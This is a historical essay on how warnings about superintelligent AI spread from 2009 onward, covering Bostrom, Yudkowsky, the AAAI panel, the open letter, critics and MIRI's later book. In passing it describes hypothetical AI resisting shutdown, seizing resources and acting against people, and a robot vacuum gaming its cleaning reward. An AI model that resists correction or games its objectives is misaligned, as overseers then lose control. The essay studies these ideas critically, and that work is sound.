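They also criticized an argument by Robin Hanson about law. Hanson thought that people should want robots to be law-abiding and capable, but need not care much about the robots' other goals, because both sides could get what they wanted by trading. Much later, when people had little left to offer, the robots might still respect people's property rights if they used the same law among themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that people obey the law because they fear punishment and benefit from cooperation, and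 that a machine more powerful than the state would have neither motive. Their reply is convincing for a single dominant machine, but Hanson was describing many robots that need the law to keep peace with one another. The two sides disagreed mainly about which future was more likely.

Yampolskiy made the same case in a paper he wrote alone, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*. He called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. In an interview that MIRI published, he said that a military drone needs ethics if it decides for itself whom to shoot. If it only finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide, he said, its makers can treat it as a product that has to meet its specification.

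Muehlhauser, who was interviewing him, thought the two approaches complemented each other, because safety engineering might be enough for limited systems but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would have to share human values. Yampolskiy answered that no such machine could be safe. He said that human values are inconsistent and keep changing, and that no proof could guarantee that a self-improving machine would keep them. This was much more pessimistic than his paper with Fox, in which they had challenged scientists to produce that kind of proof.

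Yampolskiy also argued that a clever machine would discard its friendliness as a bias, just as some people brought up to serve God later lose their faith. Muehlhauser, a former Christian, agreed that this happens to people. But he thought a machine built to pursue clearly defined goals would have no reason to regard its most basic goal as irrational, because being rational means pursuing one's own goals effectively. Yampolskiy replied that believers are the only real example anyone has. Neither man could point to a real machine of the kind they were discussing. When asked whether any of the options would work, Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent solution that was completely safe.

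### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's demand

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter for a Cambridge handbook of AI helped connect the two subjects. It begins with an imagined bank whose software recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The software does not see applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. An auditor might discover that it is using addresses in poor districts as a substitute for race, but only if people can inspect the program. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that software which takes over social roles should be transparent, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that somebody should be responsible when it fails.

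They then turned to more general machines. The designers of a toaster can imagine most of what will happen inside it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its individual moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves would tend towards winning. Similarly, the makers of a general AI would have to check what it is trying to achieve, because they could not list everything it might do.

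The hardest problem Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised concerns the quality of human ethics. If Archimedes had built a long-lasting machine with the moral code of ancient Greece, it would still accept slavery. People today are probably wrong about some moral questions too, and they don't know which. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore wrote that machine ethics must seek "human-superior (not just human-equivalent) niceness".

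The Andersons' method cannot improve on the ethics of the experts who teach it. Anderson and colleagues had said that their system, MedEthEx, can learn a principle only as far as ethical experts agree, and ancient Greek experts would have taught it to accept slavery. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky offered no alternative method. They said only that people need to understand moral progress well enough to tell it apart from random change. MedEthEx had the advantage that a doctor could notice when it was wrong about a patient.

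By 2021 the founders of machine ethics were citing the advocates. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, two pieces by Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy's attack on machine ethics. They said they wanted ethical machines that do not rely on imperfect human behaviour, a fixed hierarchy of laws or "human-centric values". The Singularity Institute would have agreed with the first two exclusions in 2004. The third conflicts with what Shulman and his colleagues wanted, which was a machine whose values fully reflect humanity's. It is closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had asked for with the example of Archimedes.

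## 2009 to January 2015: scientists, books and newspapers take up the warning

While the Singularity Institute was giving up most of its public outreach, better-known people began to warn of the same danger. By the end of 2014, national newspapers had carried warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Five years earlier, a panel of leading AI researchers had considered the danger and advised telling the public that it was unlikely.

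### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 while president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. According to the AAAI's published terms of reference, the panel was to study "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long-term future of AI.

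Most of the anxiety came from outside the field. Horvitz said in The New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that AI researchers would have had to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He thought technologists were replacing religion and compared their ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

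The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism of the site but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had suddenly learned to alter genes and had halted some experiments, while AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They gave almost no reasons. The closest was their remark about disappointing progress, but it concerns how soon machines might match people and has little bearing on what such machines would do afterwards, which is the subject of premise 2.

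The panel's subgroup on these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", even though the subgroup was already proposing to assure the public that such an outcome was unlikely.

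Some panel members were less comfortable. David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, told a colleague that the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The colleague reported this in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and left wanting to speak out more, but mainly about the collection of personal data.

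The New York Times reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligence and worried more about criminals using speech synthesis, robots that can kill autonomously, and lost jobs. The headline alone suggested nearly the opposite.

### The Cambridge centre and the Terminator

In 2011 Huw Price, an Australian philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Institute's donor. Tallinn said he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) recalled that he had heard of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone in the software business who took it so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. In 2012 the three men proposed a Centre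 for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which would also study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

Price did not claim much expertise, and he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. His own argument was that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can supply, so there is no reason to think it is the highest possible. Intelligence also gives people control of their surroundings, he argued, and they may lose that control if technology escapes those limits.

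Price asked anyone who doubted that machines could get so far whether a machine could do what a fish does, or an early mammal. Sceptics must draw the line somewhere, and then say what biology does next that no machine could do. This is a good reply to people who think machine intelligence is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help to predict when anyone will build it.

Price wanted to give the subject "academic respectability". He told the University of Cambridge that excluding these risks from serious investigation because they sound like science fiction was itself dangerous. He also compared the threat from AI to the threat people pose to gorillas, which are going extinct because people control the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to them.

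Press coverage focused on robots. Cambridge had announced the project in April 2012, but the press took it up in late November, as a LessWrong reader noted in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* began with a picture of the Terminator and explained Skynet, the computer system in those films, before it named the centre's founders. Fox News announced a centre for "Terminator studies". *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's philosophy blog, lists such headlines, including one about Cambridge "boffins" and the "RISE of the MACHINES".

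At the end of its report, the BBC quoted Price warning of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The paperclip maximiser illustrates the same point, which contradicts the picture at the top of the page. The three founders were well known enough to get the warning into the newspapers, but they had no more control than the Singularity Institute over how editors framed it.

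### Books for general readers

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013. Its title recalls Good's remark that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, and its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, recalls Vinge. Barrat wrote for general readers and did not work for any of the organisations promoting the argument. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, wrote the much shorter *Smarter Than Us* (2014), which MIRI published.

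Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, made their case in seven pages of *Think*, a journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. They gave two reasons why machines might suddenly overtake people. One was self-improvement. The other was "computing overhang", which could occur even if machines never redesigned themselves. If programmers take a long time to work out the software for general intelligence, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime, and plenty of cheap computing power will be available to run the software once it exists.

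Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that $1 million of hardware could already run one AI as able as a person, but nobody writes the software for another twenty years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in that period, and $1 million then runs 2^10, or 1,024, copies. The AI population could therefore grow very fast from the first day. But if the software comes first and hardware is scarce, even a rich laboratory could run only a few copies.

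Muehlhauser and Bostrom restated the paperclip maximiser argument with a more respectable-sounding goal: solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. They added that the machine would know that people object to losing the resources they live on, so it would have a reason to act against them first.

They then answered three objections. The first was that the AI could be kept locked up. They replied that other teams would soon build their own and might be less careful. The second was that a more intelligent machine would be more moral, and they answered it by repeating premise 3. The third was that it was too early to work on the problem. They replied that companies have more incentive to be fast than to be safe, and that curiosity can override caution. This explains why safety work might come too late, but not how anyone can do it before knowing what the machines will look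 like. They gave a better answer by listing questions that researchers could already study, such as how an AI could keep its goals when its picture of the world changes.

Bostrom developed the same case at much greater length in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. He examined why a machine would acquire resources and resist being switched off, and he reviewed possible remedies, including confining the machine, limiting the scope of its goals, and specifying human values indirectly. The book had the references and careful qualifications that *Creating Friendly AI* lacked, and AI researchers cited it within months.

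Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom and similar writers left out politics and framed the danger as a technical problem of giving a machine the right goals. He imagined that engineers had solved this problem in an economy where firms compete to grow as fast as possible. He argued that firms that paid their workers or owners more than necessary would lose to their competitors, so machines that served the market perfectly could still ruin most people. Bostrom had suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make someone rich. Pueyo replied that a tiny share buys very little if food stays scarce and its price rises with everyone else's income. In 2005, Hibbard had wanted voters to consider such questions, but the successful books of 2014 did not revive his plan for a mass movement.

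### Four scientists and *Transcendence*

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, prompted the article. The newspaper's headline attributed the warning to Hawking alone.

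They pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri as early signs of more advances to come. They argued that no law of physics prevents anyone from arranging particles to compute better than a brain does, and cited Good for the possibility that machines would then improve themselves repeatedly. Success in creating AI, they wrote, would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They compared the world's response to hearing from superior aliens that they will arrive in a few decades, and replying that we'll leave the lights on.

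The comparison with aliens assumes that the visitors are certain to come and have told us roughly when, but the scientists claimed only that an explosive transition was possible.

Ten years earlier the Singularity Institute had also tied its message to a film, but its press release criticised Asimov's laws and never mentioned extinction. The scientists warned that humanity might end, but did not explain why a machine would end it. They wrote that such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons nobody understands, and that it might be impossible to control. They left out premise 3, so readers who did not know that a badly chosen goal is enough to make a machine dangerous could easily imagine the resentful robots they had seen in films. The blogger Eugene Wei had already quoted the text on 22 April, before *The Independent* printed it, in a post titled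 *We should take Skynet seriously*.

The tone had also changed. Emerson had asked for volunteers and offered the hope that the Institute itself would build a humane machine. Hawking and his colleagues, who were not offering to build one, asked everyone to consider what could be done. They complained that there was little serious research outside four non-profit institutes, including MIRI and the Cambridge centre.

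Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were less disinterested in making this complaint than they appeared. All three sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) announced that week, and Tegmark had co-founded another of the four organisations, the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper's author notes gave university posts but not these connections. Still, none of the authors had a product to sell, and only Russell worked in AI.

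### Musk and the demon

Elon Musk, who ran the electric car company Tesla Motors and the rocket company SpaceX, reached an even larger audience with much shorter statements. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and mentioned *The Terminator*. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon.

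Musk's comparison of AI to a demon fits premise 4, since the summoner cannot control the demon. But it also implies malice, which Bostrom's machine does not need to be dangerous. By the following spring, the press had merged the two ideas. In the *New York Times* article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) wrote that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". Hawking and his co-authors had not mentioned self-awareness or a wish to do harm.

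### The open letter of January 2015

Musk, Tallinn and dozens of researchers attended a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. On 11 January the institute released an open letter. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 people had signed by then, including the president of the AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Within a week more than 4,000 people had signed.

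The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very mild. Its signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter contains nothing about superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and no call to slow down.

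These omissions allowed people with differing views to sign the letter. Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Goertzel all signed, after years of arguing with one another about how to make AI safe. So did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading researchers in neural networks. At least eight members of the AAAI panel signed, and both of its chairs were among the ten named authors when the letter appeared in *AI Magazine* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). A person could agree with every sentence of the letter and still think an intelligence explosion was nonsense, so signing it did not imply agreement with the Singularity Institute's argument.

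The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), whose first half covered unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, privacy and reliable software. One of the document's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score well by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2006 with the example of a galaxy full of smiling faces, but the vacuum cleaner example is much easier for an engineer to take seriously.

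In the second half, they turned to more powerful systems and called for research on "corrigible" ones. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, these would let people shut them down or change their purpose. They discussed superintelligence and the intelligence explosion just before the conclusion.

In their section on control, they quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and its wish for more research. They left out the words between these passages, in which the panel also doubted a large-scale loss of control. That omission is hard to justify in a section on control. They also quoted *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a plan for a long-running study at Stanford, in which Horvitz now asked how a dangerous superintelligence might arise and what research could prevent it.

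Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a modest investment in safety research is justified if there is more than a negligible chance of building machines better than people at most mental tasks, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They did not claim that catastrophe was likely. Surveys in 2012 and 2013 suggest that their condition was met. According to Pueyo, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. But unlike an insurance policy, which pays out if the house burns down, early safety research might turn out to be useless, as Karnofsky had predicted.

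On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, most of it intended for AI researchers. The donation was more than 18 times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009.

Journalists mentioned some of what the letter had left out. *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, in the trade magazine CIO, described the letter as addressing concerns about AI "developing beyond human control".

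### Killer robots were a separate campaign

Another campaign about dangerous machines, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, started in London on 23 April 2013. The campaign was a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for an international treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated the coalition, said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" in battlefield decisions.

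These weapons only have to find a target and fire, which does not require general intelligence. Several countries were already developing them and could deploy them within 20 years, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Ban Killer Robots Launch in London* (2013). A treaty can bind the generals and ministers who would be responsible for them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, however, feared a machine that no government could command, including the one that built it, and a rule about who gives the order to fire would not help with that.

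The public could easily confuse the two campaigns, because newspapers illustrated both with the Terminator. Good Authority noted that a stock photograph of attacking Terminators accompanied coverage of an international meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. The two groups also had contact with each other. Hawking and his co-authors mentioned a ban on such weapons as a near-term issue, and the open letter's research document included the question of whether a ban could be enforced. In its *Artificial intelligence research call*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter for including its concerns.

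### What the sceptics replied

Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at MIT, responded to the warnings in November 2014 with an essay, "Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat". He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years. In his view, people had seen real progress in one part of the field and wrongly concluded that machines with wills of their own were close. Andrew Ng, who had been on the AAAI panel, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

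Both men made a strong point about timing, since a program that recognises photographs is a long way from one that can run a company or design its successor. But "malevolent" and "evil" describe Musk's demon better than Bostrom's indifferent machine. Ng's comparison also holds only if people could wait to start work until the problem was close. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, Yampolskiy (2021) replied, much as the Institute had, that safety might take even longer to develop than superintelligence.

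Yampolskiy also argued that expertise in building AI is not expertise in making it safe, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. That argument applies to safety design, but Brooks and Ng were mainly answering the question of how soon such machines would exist. People who build AI are about the best sources available on that question, even if they are not very reliable. Yampolskiy added that they have careers and shares to protect, but institutes that ask for donations to prevent a catastrophe have an interest too.

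### Why the warning spread when it did

The argument had hardly changed, so it cannot explain why scientists and newspapers took up the warning when they did. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and most of what Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote in 2014 was in Yudkowsky's papers by 2006. Bostrom's book presented the argument better, but the Cambridge centre had made headlines two years before the book came out.

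The speakers' fame explains the newspapers' interest well. Warwick was a professor when he warned of a takeover in 1995, and Joy was a celebrated programmer when *Wired* put him on its cover in 2000. Both got wide coverage long before machines could reliably recognise a face. The speakers in 2012 and 2014 were even more eminent. Press reports on the Cambridge centre led with robots, but in 2014 *The Independent* put Hawking's name in its headline.

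Fame is a poorer explanation of why AI researchers changed their minds. Hawking could get into any newspaper, but he had no special authority among computer scientists on what their programs would soon do. Selman gave a different reason in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that in 2009 the panel saw no great urgency and found outside warnings too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

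Selman said this mattered so much because researchers had spent fifty years writing programs that could plan and reason, on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Robots could hardly see or hear. Neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that many researchers had abandoned, began to fill that gap once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and all the older techniques then became more useful. Selman thought much work remained, since machines still could not work out what was made of Styrofoam in the sentence "the large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam".

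His account is one man's impression, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the change, since he had chaired the panel that doubted the danger. He also reported no consensus on what to do about the danger. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal drones but could hardly ban face recognition. He considered agreement on built-in safeguards more promising, and the open letter called for something close to that. The letter's wording also explains some of the signatures, since a researcher could sign it and still think the intelligence explosion unlikely.

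## 2015 to 2026: what the early advocacy led to

After January 2015, the early advocates received credit and blame for much of what happened in AI. Admirers say the advocates founded a research field and prepared the public for later campaigns. Critics say they helped start the companies they feared and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. These causal claims depend on what would have happened without the campaigns, which is much harder to establish than who met whom.

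### The research field

The field was still small in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's $10 million for research grants could have funded both for five years.

GiveWell was much more receptive to the subject than Karnofsky had been three years earlier. Its staff had contacted senior computer scientists and looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk, but found them largely unconvincing. They kept two of Karnofsky's doubts, that narrower AI might change the world first and that tools might arrive before agents. But they thought the high stakes and great uncertainty favoured preparing.

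By then GiveWell also had links to the early advocates. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, worked there as a research analyst. GiveWell's scientific advisers included Steinhardt and Amodei, who had discussed strategy with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2013. Amodei went beyond MIRI's concerns, suggesting that the effect of AI on relations between states, including nuclear deterrence, might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

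*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the community that grew from these beginnings. It traces the community to the early 2000s and examines its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It attributes the community's basic ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously). In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through his FTX Future Fund. The community survived after his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

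The early advocates clearly helped to create this community, but it is more doubtful that they created AI safety research, because much of it has other origins. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers on AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from influential work. They kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour. This last category includes work on machines that rewrite their own code and machines that let people correct them, which were the Singularity Institute's main concerns. They concluded that AI safety continues the older safety engineering of aircraft, medicines and computer networks.

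The search method biases the results toward that conclusion. A search for "robust" finds many papers on classification errors whose authors may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also left out LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where the advocates' successors did much of their work. The results still show that much research on making AI reliable did not depend on the advocates.

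Academic citations can also understate the advocates' role. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014 with first presenting alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals compatible with human values, as a separate agenda for preventing disasters. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, though the worry itself predates his work. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

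Researchers would probably have turned to AI safety even without the early advocates, once neural networks began to work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications increased from 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning, the use of large neural networks. The advocates contributed by keeping questions about self-improving machines and machines that resist correction under discussion while few computer scientists were interested. Some of the people they had persuaded were later in a position to advise donors.

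This route outside the universities may have had a drawback. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. One person coded the papers, and the sample included no ordinary AI research for comparison, so the pilot cannot show that alignment papers cite such checks less often than other AI papers.

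### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel and won his backing at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference Yudkowsky hosted. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that they met at a party at Thiel's home. Both accounts could be true if Thiel gave the party for Summit guests.

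Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so at the party he talked to him about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three DeepMind founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) gives Yudkowsky a larger part, writing that he shaped Thiel's early AI investments, inspired one of the founders and helped connect DeepMind with Thiel.

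Tallinn, who was funding the Singularity Institute at the time, also invested in DeepMind, but people sometimes exaggerate his role. In the LessWrong comment *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn corrected a writer who had named the two men as DeepMind's funders. He missed the first round, invested through his fund in the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

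Hassabis might have reached Thiel without the Summit, since he was already looking for him and said he had been "preparing for that meeting for a year". Finding another investor might have been harder. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with the idea. By late 2012 he refused to invest more because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. The introduction therefore mattered most in DeepMind's first two years, before Google bought it in 2014. Much of this history depends on Hassabis's own account. He is the source of the chess story, and Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s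 Demis Hassabis*.

The link to OpenAI is less direct. *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI companies at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, where Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was a guest. That December, Musk helped to found OpenAI with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator. According to the subheading in ABS News Service's reprint of the article (2023), the people most afraid of AI decided that they should be the ones to build it, and distrust then drove them to compete.

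Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and funded safety research before he funded a laboratory. Altman was also influenced by Thiel. Hagey traces Altman's interest in ambitious technology, including AI, to Thiel's complaint that technological progress had stagnated, which is nearly the opposite of a warning. The two men also discussed DeepMind's progress.

The claim that the Summit led to DeepMind, and DeepMind to OpenAI, is less certain than either step alone, because both steps must hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that DeepMind would have failed without the Summit, and a 50% chance that OpenAI would not exist if DeepMind had failed. The chance that the Summit made the difference to OpenAI by this route is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

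If neither company had existed, someone else might have built similar systems. *Transformer* points out that less than a decade ago a handful of graphics processors were enough to train a language model, and that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the advocates introduced the founders of one leading company to an early investor and gave at least one founder of another a reason to start it.

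That is still an uncomfortable result for people who wanted to prevent a disaster, and it follows from what they asked for. The Singularity Institute had told its supporters for years that superintelligence was coming and that careful people should build it first. A listener with more money or more confidence could accept both claims and start his own project.

### Attention to present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the whole tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's introduction to the pair's 2024 paper, examines how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics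 movement of the twentieth century, and that the movement's discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people pursuing artificial general intelligence. They write that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the systems' makers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

A prediction about machines with badly chosen goals could be correct even if it came from people with ugly views. But Gebru and Torres are right that the people who feared superintelligence and the people who wanted it were often the same, as at the Singularity Institute. They recommend that researchers work on systems with defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety protocols, and someone who fears extinction could accept that recommendation.

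Other critics complain that talk of extinction takes attention from harm happening now. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes at the start of a reply. Hoes and Gilardi tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

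The researchers showed some participants five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and showed others five headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

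The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, but slightly higher in the third and largest.

The drop in the second experiment was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects existed, about three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. After correction for this, the drop had a *p*-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

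These experiments answer the complaint as it applies to ordinary readers, at least for the few minutes after they see a headline. A person can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Surveys of newspaper readers cannot show whether one subject pushed out the other in those institutions.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and judged many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated. They also listed signs of political influence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed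 it.

These examples show that the warning reached politicians, but not that those politicians would otherwise have dealt with biased software or lost jobs. Bareis and colleagues also suggest that Thiel's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk into American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with Thiel's present opinions. He once funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, but according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he told a closed-door audience that in this century the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

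### MIRI's return to public persuasion

MIRI had given up most of its public work in the winter of 2012 to 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Around 2022 it made warning about the danger of superintelligent AI its main task. One of its employees later said that a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had come to essentially nothing but had still been the right bet.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments should stop the race to build one. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. The AI researcher Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon all endorsed it, so MIRI had found readers far outside the mailing lists where people once argued about Friendly AI.

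Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky's earlier writing but less coherent. She mainly objected that the argument had not changed although the technology had. In 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined programs that people wrote by hand. Modern systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Collier thought this might give them some human values.

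A MIRI employee replied that the case had never depended on the kind of program. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to end wars or extend human life would be very hard to make safe, and that a neural network is worse than a hand-written program because even its makers do not understand how it works. Another commenter noticed that this defends a weaker claim than the book's, since an AI could be very hard to make safe without being almost certain to kill everyone. Goertzel had objected in 2010 to the same step from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

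MIRI can fairly keep the general argument, since none of its premises concern how a machine works inside. MIRI's confidence is harder to defend, because the chance that a machine ends up with goals people can live with may well depend on how it learned them. Yudkowsky's reasoning from before modern neural networks is of limited use in judging that chance.

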